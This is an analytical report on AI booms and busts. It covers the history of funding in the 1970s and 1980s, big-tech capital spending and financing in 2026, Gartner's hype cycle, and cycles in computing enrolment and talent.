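Published methods, such as the transformer, and downloadable models remain available after funding falls, so most gains in efficiency are permanent. The most likely exception is unpublished knowledge, which could be lost if the company holding it failed. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% of the differences in performance between models to methods or data specific to one developer.

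The steady rate is much less certain. Ho acknowledges that the 2024 study behind the threefold figure assumed exponential growth that depended only on time, and equal software quality across companies. Its smooth curve therefore partly reflects those assumptions. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. The experiments suggest that progress comes from a few large discoveries separated by small refinements.

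Algorithmic efficiency is better described as a random walk with drift than as mean-reverting, because it has no usual level to return to. The drift depends on research staff, data and compute, so an analyst should expect it to fall if these inputs stop growing. Uncertainty about the size of the drift is a larger problem for forecasts. Over five years, a 1.57-fold gain each year compounds to about 10-fold, a threefold gain to 243-fold and a tenfold gain to 100,000-fold.

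## What past AI booms and busts show

Funding for AI research has stopped growing before, and some of it collapsed. Histories usually describe two such episodes, one in the 1970s and one that began in 1987. There are figures for both on what fell, how far, and whether it recovered, but they are patchy, and some of the best-known falls have no year-by-year data.

### The 1970s: cuts at a few laboratories

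In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a survey of AI to Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for university research. He supported work on industrial automation and on how the brain functions, but opposed funding a separate science of machine intelligence to unite the two. The council then cut its funding for AI. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), a study of AI start-ups, puts the time to recovery at ten years. Funding recovered with Alvey, a government programme that began in 1983. The published histories contain no yearly budgets, so the size of the cut is unknown.

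The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. If so, the survey was not an outside event that would justify placing a structural break in 1973, because the council already wanted to make the cut.

In the United States, most of the money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, originally ARPA). During the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the military to research with a direct military use, first through the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 and then, according to Haigh, through a 1973 law aimed at ARPA. Accounts differ on whether this reduced AI funding. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that DARPA moved money out of robotics and demanded more tangible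 results, but hardly reduced its funding for the three main centres (MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon). Phillips writes that DARPA's AI funding was declining by the late 1970s. Neither account gives yearly figures that could settle the question.

In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to computers that could understand continuous speech, and intended to fund five more years. The best system may have exceeded its targets, but nobody had fully worked out in advance how to test it, and DARPA let the programme end amid the dispute over whether it had. Large-scale funding for speech recognition returned in 1984, about eight years after the programme ended.

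Meanwhile the field was growing. SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. That is growth of about 23% a year from 1973, during what many people now call the first AI winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Membership measures interest, so it can't show that laboratories kept their budgets, but it does show that the cuts did not shrink the field.

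### The 1980s: a boom in expert systems

The next boom rested on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. The best-known example, XCON, worked out how to configure the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM. Some start-ups sold tools for writing rules, and others sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language that most AI researchers used. Typical estimates put investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone, according to Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026).

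Governments joined in after Japan started its Fifth Generation project in 1981, which aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. The American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, announced in 1983 with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. The National Research Council gives these federal figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
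| All federal AI research | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Part from Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| DARPA's basic AI research | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

The middle row is the difference between the Council's totals with and without the programme. Total funding grew by 49%, 60%, 2% and 7% in successive years. Growth almost stopped in 1987, the year the industry began to collapse, but funding had not fallen by the end of the series. In 1988 DARPA cut its basic research funding by 18%, but agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs, and total basic research funding stayed at about $86 million.

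The Council gives only partial figures for later years. DARPA's information sciences budget, which contained its basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. That is a different budget line, so an analyst can't combine it with the earlier series to find when federal funding peaked.

### The collapse from 1987

Company sales fell much faster than public funding. Symbolics, the leading maker of Lisp machines, launched its first product in 1981. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues report in *Symbolics, Inc* that product revenue fell 45% in two years, from $101.6 million in the 1986 financial year to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Service revenue doubled over the same period, to $25.5 million, so total revenue fell by only 29%. The trade news service Tech Monitor reported that the company was laying off 160 people, 17% of its staff. Symbolics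 filed for bankruptcy a few years later.

The software companies declined more slowly. Of the four best-known expert-system firms, Carnegie Group and Inference survived until they were acquired in 1998 and 1999, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

Conference attendance took longest to recover, about 25 years from peak to full recovery. Haigh, in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), dates the peak to 1986, the low point to about 1999 and the full recovery to the early 2010s.

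The year attendance peaked is uncertain. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) charts attendance from 1984, but IJCAI, one of the two big general conferences, met only every other year, so AI Index filled each gap with the average of the years on either side. In 1986 only the other conference, AAAI, took place. It drew about 5,100 people, according to *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*. IJCAI drew about the same number in 1987, when AAAI also met, so actual attendance at the two conferences was higher in 1987 than in 1986.

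Attendance also reflects both research and commercial interest, since AAAI-86 had 110 exhibitors. Researchers submitted 817 papers to that meeting, according to ConfIDent's *AAAI 1986* (2023), and 926 to the 1990 meeting, according to AAAI (2023). Research activity was still rising three years into the collapse, so much of the early fall in attendance probably came from vendors and their customers. Working applications became scarcer. At a new conference that accepted only systems in use, Senator counted 30 papers in 1989, 16 in 1993 and 18 in 1996.

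| Indicator | Rise | Fall | Recovery | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI funding | Unknown | Cut after 1973 | From 1983 | No yearly series |
| DARPA's AI funding, 1970s | Large from 1962 | Disputed | Large increase from 1983 | No yearly series |
| DARPA's speech programme | $3 million a year from 1971 | To zero in 1976 | 1984 | Budget only |
| SIGART membership | 1,241 (1973) to 3,500 (1978) | None in the 1970s | | Scattered years |
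| US federal AI funding | $106 million (1984) to $274 million (1988) | None before the series ends | | Yearly, 1984–1988 |
| Symbolics' product revenue | From nothing to $101.6 million (1986) | 45% in two years | Never | Yearly |
| Conference attendance | Peak about 1986 | Until about 1999 | Early 2010s | Yearly from 1984, with filled gaps |
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | Peak in the 1980s | By more than two-thirds by 2010 | After 2010 | Yearly |
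| AI-related US patents | About 100 (1985) to over 900 (1996) | None | | Yearly |

### What kept growing

Patents in the last row grew by about 22% a year through the worst of the bust. Some of that growth came from a change in the rules on patenting algorithms, and some from companies building AI techniques into ordinary products. Teaching also held up. In 1991 the ACM's model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should cover.

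The most important series that did not revert was the cost of computing. The histories of AI contain no price series for it, but speech recognition gives a rough idea of how much computing improved. At IBM in the late 1970s, James and Janet Baker wrote a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one spoken sentence on a mainframe. In July 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, launched a program with a 23,000-word vocabulary for personal computers. If a sentence takes five seconds to say and the later program kept up with the speaker, decoding became about 720 times faster in some 19 years, or roughly 40% faster each year, on a far cheaper machine. Better algorithms account for part of the speedup.

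The Bakers' statistical method came out of the speech programme that DARPA ended in 1976. Work on it continued at IBM and elsewhere without the programme's funding, and the method became commercially useful once ordinary computers could run it.

Neural networks took longer to succeed. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine with a single layer of 512 adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how little one layer could do, and by the 1980s neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way to train several layers, but it needed vast amounts of data and computing power. In 2012 Hinton and two students ran such a network, AlexNet, on cheap graphics chips and easily won the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

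Cheap computing did not revive every abandoned method. The Cyc project spent more than $500 million and used 400 researchers to write down everyday knowledge as rules. Its founder planned for it to learn the rest by reading, but it has not reached that point, even with 30 million rules. Expert systems were also limited by the difficulty of getting knowledge out of people, and faster chips did little to help. A compounding input such as computing power therefore revives only the methods that were short of it.

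### Why the booms ended, and what applies today

Exaggerated promises, the most common explanation for AI busts, did damage when results failed to follow. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to perform every human function in an organisation in much less than 25 years. DARPA's funding still grew for most of the following decade, so large promises did not by themselves bring a bust. Haigh also points out that promoters of computer graphics and databases made over-optimistic predictions, which the technology eventually met and surpassed. Companies make equally large promises today, but measured capabilities have often risen faster than forecast, as Cotra found with time horizons.

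Expert systems also worked poorly outside the laboratory. They gave unreliable answers near the limits of their programmed knowledge, could not learn, and needed constant maintenance. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal systems. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would have cost about $9 million a year, well below DEC's reported saving, so XCON probably paid for itself. But few companies had a task of that size, and a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

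This explanation partly applies today. Senator cites an MIT project which found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. But maintenance should be less of a problem, because language models learn from text instead of hand-written rules, and a developer can spread the cost of updating a model over all its customers.

Cheap general-purpose computers finished off the Lisp machine. In the 1970s ordinary computers ran Lisp badly. In one comparison that Graylin and colleagues cite, a short program took up 576 bits on a standard computer, the PDP-10, and 160 bits on a Lisp machine. But makers of ordinary workstations, such as Sun, had many more customers and could improve their products faster. If a special machine starts out A times better, its lead lasts

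ln A / (g₁ − g₂)

years, where g₁ and g₂ are the yearly growth rates, in logarithms, of the ordinary and the special machine. A fivefold lead would disappear in about five years if ordinary machines improved by 50% a year and special ones by 10%. Those rates are only an illustration, but a lead of that length would fit Symbolics, whose sales started falling about six years after its first product.

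Graylin and colleagues blame Symbolics' management more than its market. They argue that the company had no clear goal, let its researchers set its direction, and tried to make everything itself, from chips to email software. But Tech Monitor reported that Texas Instruments' industrial automation and AI business lost money in 1987, partly because a major customer, presumably Symbolics' rival Lisp Machine Inc, had gone bankrupt. Companies with different managers failed at the same time, so the cheaper alternatives probably mattered more.

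Today's AI chips are less exposed to this threat. Senator notes that Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories, while AI chips come from some of the world's richest companies and work alongside other computing equipment. Chip sales could still collapse in a similar way if models became efficient enough to run well on ordinary devices. Sales would then fall because AI had become cheaper, so a drop in chip revenue alone would not show that the technology had stalled.

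The last explanation is budget politics. The restrictions of 1969 and 1973 came out of the Vietnam War, and cuts under President Reagan helped scale back Strategic Computing. Politics would explain why the bust was not worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which is unlikely to have happened if the technology itself had run out of uses.

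Haigh argues that the early field depended on government because it was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers, and had no products that could attract other sponsors. Companies now sell AI to paying customers, so Congress could not end the boom by cutting research grants. But the field is more concentrated and more expensive than ever, and a few company boards could cause a fall in spending as abrupt as any that DARPA caused.

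### Predictions of a third winter

At the 1984 AAAI meeting, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, five years later, Strategic Computing had collapsed, Japan had given up, the start-ups had failed and researchers had renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. Much of this had happened by the end of the decade. McDermott gave specific events and a deadline, so his warning is easy to check, but it wasn't quite a forecast because he called the scenario unlikely.

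Later warnings have been less accurate. Gams (2019) asked in *Report from IJCAI 2019, Top AI Conference for 50 years* whether AI or the world economy would have a crisis first. Submissions to the conference had risen by more than 30% in two years. The economy's crisis came first, with the pandemic in 2020. In April 2023, Glover (2023) wrote in *What Is AI Winter?* that an AI winter was coming and explained how to recognise one. Spending on AI chips then tripled in 2024 and rose again in 2025.

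On McDermott's five-year timescale, the crisis that Gams asked about should have arrived by 2024, but it did not. Glover's winter would have until 2028 to arrive. Two examples can't show how often such warnings fail.

Conference attendance is a poor check on warnings made since 2018. It grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*. Many conferences have since moved online or become hybrid, and the figures in Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) include people who joined online, so those from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

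Anyone who predicts a bust every year is likely to be right eventually. If a bust had a 10% chance of starting in any year, someone with no information who kept predicting one would have a 65% chance of being right within ten years. A warning is informative only if it includes a date and the series expected to fall.

### What two episodes can prove

If both earlier booms ended in a bust, and an analyst considered every possible bust rate equally likely before looking at history, the estimated chance that the next boom also ends in a bust is 75%, with a 95% range from 29% to 99%. If Haigh is right that the 1970s were not a bust for the field as a whole, only one of the two booms ended in a bust, and the estimate drops to 50%, with a range from 9% to 91%.

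An analyst can count the neural network boom that began in 2012 either as the start of the present boom or as an earlier boom that did not end in a bust. Counting it as an earlier boom lowers the two estimates to 60% and 40%. The estimate therefore ranges from 40% to 75% depending on which episodes the analyst counts, even before the analyst considers any evidence about the present. The episodes are also not independent, because DARPA was the main American funder in both.

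According to Senator, a boom can end in disillusionment, as the expert systems boom did, deflate slowly to a stable level, or prove justified, as the internet boom did despite a crash along the way. These two examples are too few to estimate how likely each outcome is.

The statistical tests do no better, because the attendance record contains only one long fall and one long recovery.

Calling a period a "winter" also affects which evidence people collect. Haigh notes that insiders' histories follow government funding, and that any cuts hurt most at the famous laboratories, whose researchers were the most likely to write memoirs and give speeches. Once historians had labelled the 1970s a winter, they relied mainly on Lighthill's report and DARPA's restrictions as evidence and left out the near-tripling of SIGART's membership. Haigh's own indicators are selective in the other direction, because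 membership and mentions in books don't measure budgets.

An analyst can avoid the problem by naming the indicator, the place and the dates. Between 1986 and 1988, for example, Symbolics' product revenue fell by 45%, while US federal funding for AI research rose by 9%.

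## Judging today's investment, publicity and talent

Two earlier booms are too few to show how this one will end. For investment, publicity and talent, the three indicators people most often call cyclical, it is more useful to identify what would cause each one to fall and check whether that cause is already present.

### How fast capital spending is growing

The four largest US spenders, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, had capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025, according to the news site Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. It also notes that the $210 billion they spent in the third quarter equals 84% of their 2024 spending, which makes the 2024 total about $250 billion. Their spending therefore grew by 64% in 2025 and will grow by roughly 78% in 2026 if they keep to their plans. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion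 from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts five companies and arrives at up to $828 billion.

Fitzgerald's totals also allow a split by quarter:

| 2026 | Spending by the four companies | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | about $133 billion | |
| Second quarter | about $172 billion | +29% |
| Third quarter | about $210 billion | +22% |
| Fourth quarter, if plans hold | $205–225 billion | −2% to +7% |

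By this calculation, growth almost stops at the end of the year. That is weak evidence of a turn in the cycle, because the companies' plans have tended to be too low. In January the plans totaled about $640 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

The four companies' spending can't keep growing at this speed, but it's unclear whether it will actually fall. They will spend about 2.3% of US GDP in 2026 (taking GDP as roughly $32 trillion), up from 0.9% in 2024, although some of the money goes abroad. If spending kept growing by 78% a year and GDP by 5%, the share would reach about 7% in 2028, which is near the peak of Britain's railway boom in the 1840s, and 19% in 2030.

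Forecasts often blur yearly amounts and running totals. Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects global AI capital spending of $900 billion in 2026 and $5.5 trillion "by 2030". The $5.5 trillion could be spending in 2030 alone or the total for 2026 to 2030. If it is for 2030 alone, spending will grow by 57% a year. If it is the total, growth will drop immediately to about 10% a year.

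### The capital cycle

The capital cycle, as investors call it, is the force most likely to pull investment down. High returns in an industry attract investment, and when the new capacity arrives a year or more later, prices and returns fall. Investment then dries up until old capacity wears out or demand catches up.

In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson tested this on the ships that carry coal, ore and grain. When ships were earning a lot, their prices rose and owners ordered many new ones, but returns over the following years were low. Owners who understood this pattern would have ordered less, so Greenwood and Hanson fitted a model in which owners expect high demand to last longer than it does and give too little attention to the ships their competitors are ordering. In the model, modest errors of both kinds were enough to produce very large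 swings in prices and investment.

Data centres illustrate the second mistake. Suppose the market has room for 100 new sites and five companies could build them. Each company expects the other four to build 15 apiece, which leaves 40 for itself, so each builds 40. The industry ends up with 200 sites, twice what the market can use, although every company believed it was being sensible.

AI resembles shipping in that a few companies build at the same time, in response to the same news, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to complete. But two differences would affect how a downturn went.

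Ships last for decades, so a glut of ships can depress prices for many years. AI chips age much faster. Their performance per dollar is rising by 49% a year, so a buyer three years from now will get about 3.3 times as much computing for the same money, and chips bought today will have lost most of their value whether or not there is a glut. Excess chip capacity would therefore clear sooner than excess shipping capacity, but its owners would lose money faster. Buildings and power connections age more slowly, as ships do.

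The other difference is in demand. Cheaper shipping does not lead the world to burn much more coal, but cheaper AI seems to attract a lot of new use. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, and AI companies' revenue has risen steeply over the same period. That doesn't prove that lower prices caused the extra use, since the models also became more capable. If lower prices did cause it, new capacity would raise revenue as well as lower prices, and the cycle would be milder.

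### Is revenue keeping up?

In a capital cycle, returns fall after the capacity arrives. Alphabet's reported results allow a rough check. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue at the company's cloud business, which rents out computing and AI models, more than doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The business's profit margin widened to 36.2%.

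If equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, each dollar invested must bring in about 26 cents a year in cash, after running costs. Alphabet invested $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a rate of $96 billion a year, which would have to bring in about $25 billion a year. Assuming the cloud margin was no higher then than it is now, the cloud business's yearly profit has since grown by at least $22 billion. This is after depreciation (the yearly charge for equipment wearing out), so the gain in cash was larger. On this calculation, the investment of a year ago is earning the required return.

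Alphabet's capital spending will be about $200 billion in 2026. By the same rule, that spending must earn $53 billion a year, so profits would have to grow by more than twice as much as they just did. Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion in 2027.

The calculation overstates how much the cloud business has to earn back, because some of Alphabet's spending supports search and YouTube. But it also includes revenue that may not last. Part of the cloud's revenue comes from AI developers who pay with money they raised from investors, some of which are cloud and chip companies. That revenue could disappear if investors lose confidence.

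The developers' own sales are better evidence, because more of the money comes from people who use the product. The frontier companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, much faster than capital spending. But revenue started from a far smaller base, so the gap in dollars may still have widened. A manager judging returns would watch cloud margins and chip rental prices, because a capital cycle should affect both before it affects spending. So far, the only margin reported here has been rising.

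### Paying for it with other people's money

In 2026, several of the largest spenders on AI came to depend on lenders and shareholders to fund their investment. These companies have to stop investing when that funding stops, while a company that invests only its own profits can wait out a bad year.

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. Alphabet's was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and −$9.1 billion in the third. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company's capital spending of $51.4 billion was 121% of the cash from its operations, and reports that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion from shareholders in June. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter. Its shares fell 7% after it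 announced its results, although it still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

If Alphabet lost this outside money and had to fund its capital spending from operating cash flow alone, that spending would drop by 17%, from $51.4 billion a quarter to about $42.5 billion. That would still be 77% more than a year earlier, so for a company this profitable, a complete halt to fundraising would undo a few months of growth. Alphabet's plans for 2027 depend much more on outside money. If operating cash flow grows by a quarter, in line with revenue, it will come to about $210 billion, and Alphabet will need nearly $90 billion from outside to spend $300 billion.

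*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of what the four companies and Oracle have committed to spend in later years, consisting of $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started yet and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year ago. The previous count, in July, was $2.4 trillion but left out Oracle, so the difference overstates the growth. The companies report commitments differently, and some of the money is for things like television content at Amazon.

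Commitments make an early fall in spending less likely. They also make a later fall more painful, because a company that has signed a 30-year lease must pay the rent whether or not it needs the building.

Central bankers worry more about how this money is connected. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that trouble in one market is increasingly likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts these companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion and expects them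 to need more finance again in 2027. It says the commitments "could come under strain" if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

The Bank adds that borrowing on this scale may be pushing up interest rates around the world. Higher rates would raise the return that a data centre has to earn, so the boom would become more expensive as it grows, even if nobody loses faith in AI.

Investors were still confident in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold $93.5 billion of stock to the public, alongside a private sale of $26.0 billion to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The listing came within weeks of the falls in Alphabet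 and Meta.

The sale shows that money was available, but it isn't evidence that the money will last. Companies prefer to sell shares when prices are high. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler found in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000) that US firms raised more of their finance from shares, relative to debt, just before periods of low market returns. The three largest first-time share sales on record, by SpaceX, SK Hynix and Anthropic, took place between June and November 2026.

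The private part of the sale is also a small example of what the Bank means by "circular". Suppliers bought more than a fifth of the total, and Anthropic will spend some of the proceeds on their chips and data centres. At the current rate of growth, Anthropic's compute will cost about $100 billion over the next four quarters, so the sale alone would cover roughly a year of computing. Because Anthropic also has fast-growing revenue, the money should last considerably longer.

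### A verdict on investment

The growth rate is almost certain to fall back, on arithmetic alone, but the level of spending is harder to predict. Heavy spending by a few competitors, long building times and growing dependence on outside finance all fit the capital cycle. Rising cloud margins and several years of signed commitments suggest that a downturn would come later, though neither rules one out. Yearly spending seems somewhat more likely than not, perhaps 60%, to fall at least a quarter below its peak before 2032. Nobody has good evidence about where it would settle afterwards. The series has no record of returning to any level, and a return to the $250 billion of 2024 would need a far larger fall than the loss of outside finance could cause at Alphabet.

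A drop of that size would slow the growth of training compute much more than it would shrink the stock of working chips.

### The hype cycle

Gartner, a research and consulting company, has published its "hype cycle", a chart of expectations of a technology over time, since 1995. A breakthrough (the "innovation trigger") sets off publicity, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They drop into a "trough of disillusionment" when early projects fail. As users work out what the technology is good for, expectations recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and settle on a "plateau of productivity".

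The first half has a plausible mechanism. Attention is finite, so a topic that takes up more of it must displace others, and news loses its novelty. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) reports that a hashtag that reached Twitter's top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Individual stories about AI surely fade in the same way, but a field may not, because it can keep producing new ones.

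The curve is hard to test because Gartner doesn't measure publicity. Its analysts judge where each technology stands on the same curve, so the chart can't show a technology following a different one. Researchers can still check whether technologies move along the curve in order from one year to the next.

Most technologies do not seem to follow Gartner's hype cycle. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in how the reports had placed technologies. They thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, but that researchers might do better to build them into other models of how technologies mature. In the same year, the investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 entries in Gartner's charts for emerging technologies since 2000. Over 50 appeared for only one year,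 and only a handful moved along the whole curve roughly as expected.

The Economist repeated the exercise in August 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten never come out. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, they imply that half of all technologies reach a trough, with 20% of the total recovering and 30% not.

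These numbers are useful as a base rate, but they probably overstate failure. Gartner's analysts pick technologies that people are already talking about, and a technology that drops off the chart may have failed or become ordinary. Case studies also show that hype doesn't follow a single shape. In 2013, Harro van Lente and colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and found that the three hypes differed in how high they rose and how far they fell.

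### Publicity for AI

AI as a whole has one documented cycle, a rise and fall in how often books mentioned it over about thirty years, between the 1980s and the 2010s. This measure changes slowly because books take time to write.

Faster measures also have problems. Google Trends, the usual source for data on web searches, scales each series so that its highest point is 100. When interest reaches a new peak, all earlier values shrink, so a chart downloaded in 2023 cannot be compared with one from 2026. People also increasingly ask chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine, so searches about AI could fall because AI has become more popular.

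Gartner placed generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in the trough of disillusionment in 2025. Spending on AI chips grew by 63% that year. If both are right, corporate users were disappointed while investment surged, and an analyst who sold chip stocks because of Gartner's chart would have made a mistake.

The same could happen with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without supervision. Gartner (2026) finds that 17% of organisations have deployed agents and that more than 60% expect to within two years. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. If 60% of organisations try agents and 40% of those give up completely, the remaining 36% would still be about twice today's share. Headlines will probably treat the cancellations as a collapse anyway.

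We have high confidence that publicity for particular AI products and ideas falls back quickly. Publicity for the field as a whole will probably decline from its present level at some point, judging by the evidence from the books, but the timing is a guess. There is little reason to expect it to follow Gartner's sequence in particular. The recovery, which is the second half of that sequence, has the weakest support, so an investor who buys in a trough because the "slope of enlightenment" comes next is relying on a pattern that fails more often than it holds.

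### The cobweb model

There is a better theory for talent. Students choose a subject partly by what its graduates earn now, but they enter the job market about four years later, along with everyone else who made the same choice. The economist Richard Freeman modelled this and fitted the model to American engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). The name comes from the pattern that successive changes in salary and supply trace on a supply and demand chart.

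Measure everything as a percentage above or below normal. Enrolment rises by b for each point of extra pay, and pay drops by d for each point of extra graduates. Today's graduates are the students who enrolled four years ago, so

enrolment(t) = −b·d·enrolment(t−4)

Suppose b·d is 0.8 and a boom lifts enrolment 20% above normal. Four years later a large class graduates, pay drops, and enrolment falls to 16% below normal. Four years after that it is 13% above, and then 10% below. The series overshoots, so it is a cycle in the strict sense, with a period of eight years. If b·d were greater than 1, the swings would grow.

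The model's weak point is its assumption that students look only at present pay. If students understood the model, they would avoid crowded subjects, and the cycle would disappear. In *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen tested a rival model in which students look ahead to a whole career. That model described the American engineering market well, and enrolment responded strongly to career prospects.

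Computer science has had large swings. The National Center for Education Statistics counts bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in the United States:

| Academic year ending | Bachelor's degrees | |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | about 42,000 | Peak |
| 1994 | about 25,000 | Low, down 42% |
| 2004 | about 59,000 | Peak |
| 2009 | about 38,000 | Low, down 36% |
| 2023 | about 113,000 | Latest high in this table |

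Both busts were deep, and both ended. But the peaks are 18 years apart, more than twice the eight years that the simple cobweb model allows. The events behind the busts don't fit the model very well either. In the 1980s many departments ran short of teachers and restricted entry, so part of the fall came from universities rather than from students reacting to pay. The second bust followed the dot-com crash, which was a shock to demand. The record looks like delayed responses to outside shocks around a rising trend.

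### The fall in computing enrolment

In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Business Standard, using the same organisation's data, reported that enrolment fell over two years by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. The undergraduate decline therefore sped up from about 6% in the first year to 12% in the second, while the graduate decline slowed from about 19% to 10%.

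These totals understate how quickly new students are turning away, because they include students who enrolled in earlier years. Suppose that there were four equal classes of 25 students in 2024, that nobody changes subject and that each class leaves after four years. For the total to fall from 100 to 94 and then to 82, the entering class has to shrink from 25 to 19 and then to 13, a drop of nearly half in two years. The true drop in entrants is smaller, because some of the real decline must come from students who switched to another subject. Still, most of the effect on the total is yet to come. If entering classes stayed at 13, total enrolment would keep falling until 2029 and end about 48% below its 2024 level, somewhat worse than the bust that ended in 1994.

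Among undergraduates, the decline is specific to the subject. Total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%, and health majors at four-year colleges gained 6.2%. The obvious explanation is that students fear AI will take entry-level programming jobs, but enrolment figures cannot confirm this.

The graduate figures are weaker evidence about AI. Master's enrolment in all subjects fell by 3.7%. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports, from a National Science Foundation survey, that new full-time enrolment in American graduate programmes in science, engineering and health had already dropped by about 10% between 2024 and 2025. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) points to new limits on federal graduate loans and the cost of study, as well as uncertainty about AI.

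What happens next depends on why entry-level pay and hiring weakened. If a decade of growth produced too many graduates, the cobweb applies. Employers will compete for the smaller classes that reach the job market from about 2029, and enrolment will recover in the early 2030s. If AI has permanently reduced the demand for junior programmers, the fall is a structural break, and a small graduating class won't bring pay back up. Starting salaries around 2030 would help to distinguish the two explanations, provided that analysts compare them with starting salaries in other subjects and not with those of earlier years.

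The two earlier recoveries and the long upward trend suggest that degree numbers will return to their earlier trend. Even a fall of 42% from the 2023 figure would leave about 65,000 degrees a year, more than at the dot-com peak. But during the earlier busts, machines couldn't do much of a new graduate's work. Degree numbers will very likely fall further over the next two years because of the classes already enrolled. The chance that they return to the old peak by the mid-2030s is no better than even.

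### AI researchers

The people who build frontier models are a much smaller group, and their job market has moved in the opposite direction. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, according to the figures Tadepalli used to estimate the returns to research. In the summer of 2025, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

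A record offer like that is a poor guide to typical pay, but it shows how scarce the most sought-after people were. A doctorate takes five years or more after a first degree, so the supply of researchers responds even more slowly than in Freeman's model, and a sudden rise in demand leads almost entirely to higher pay.

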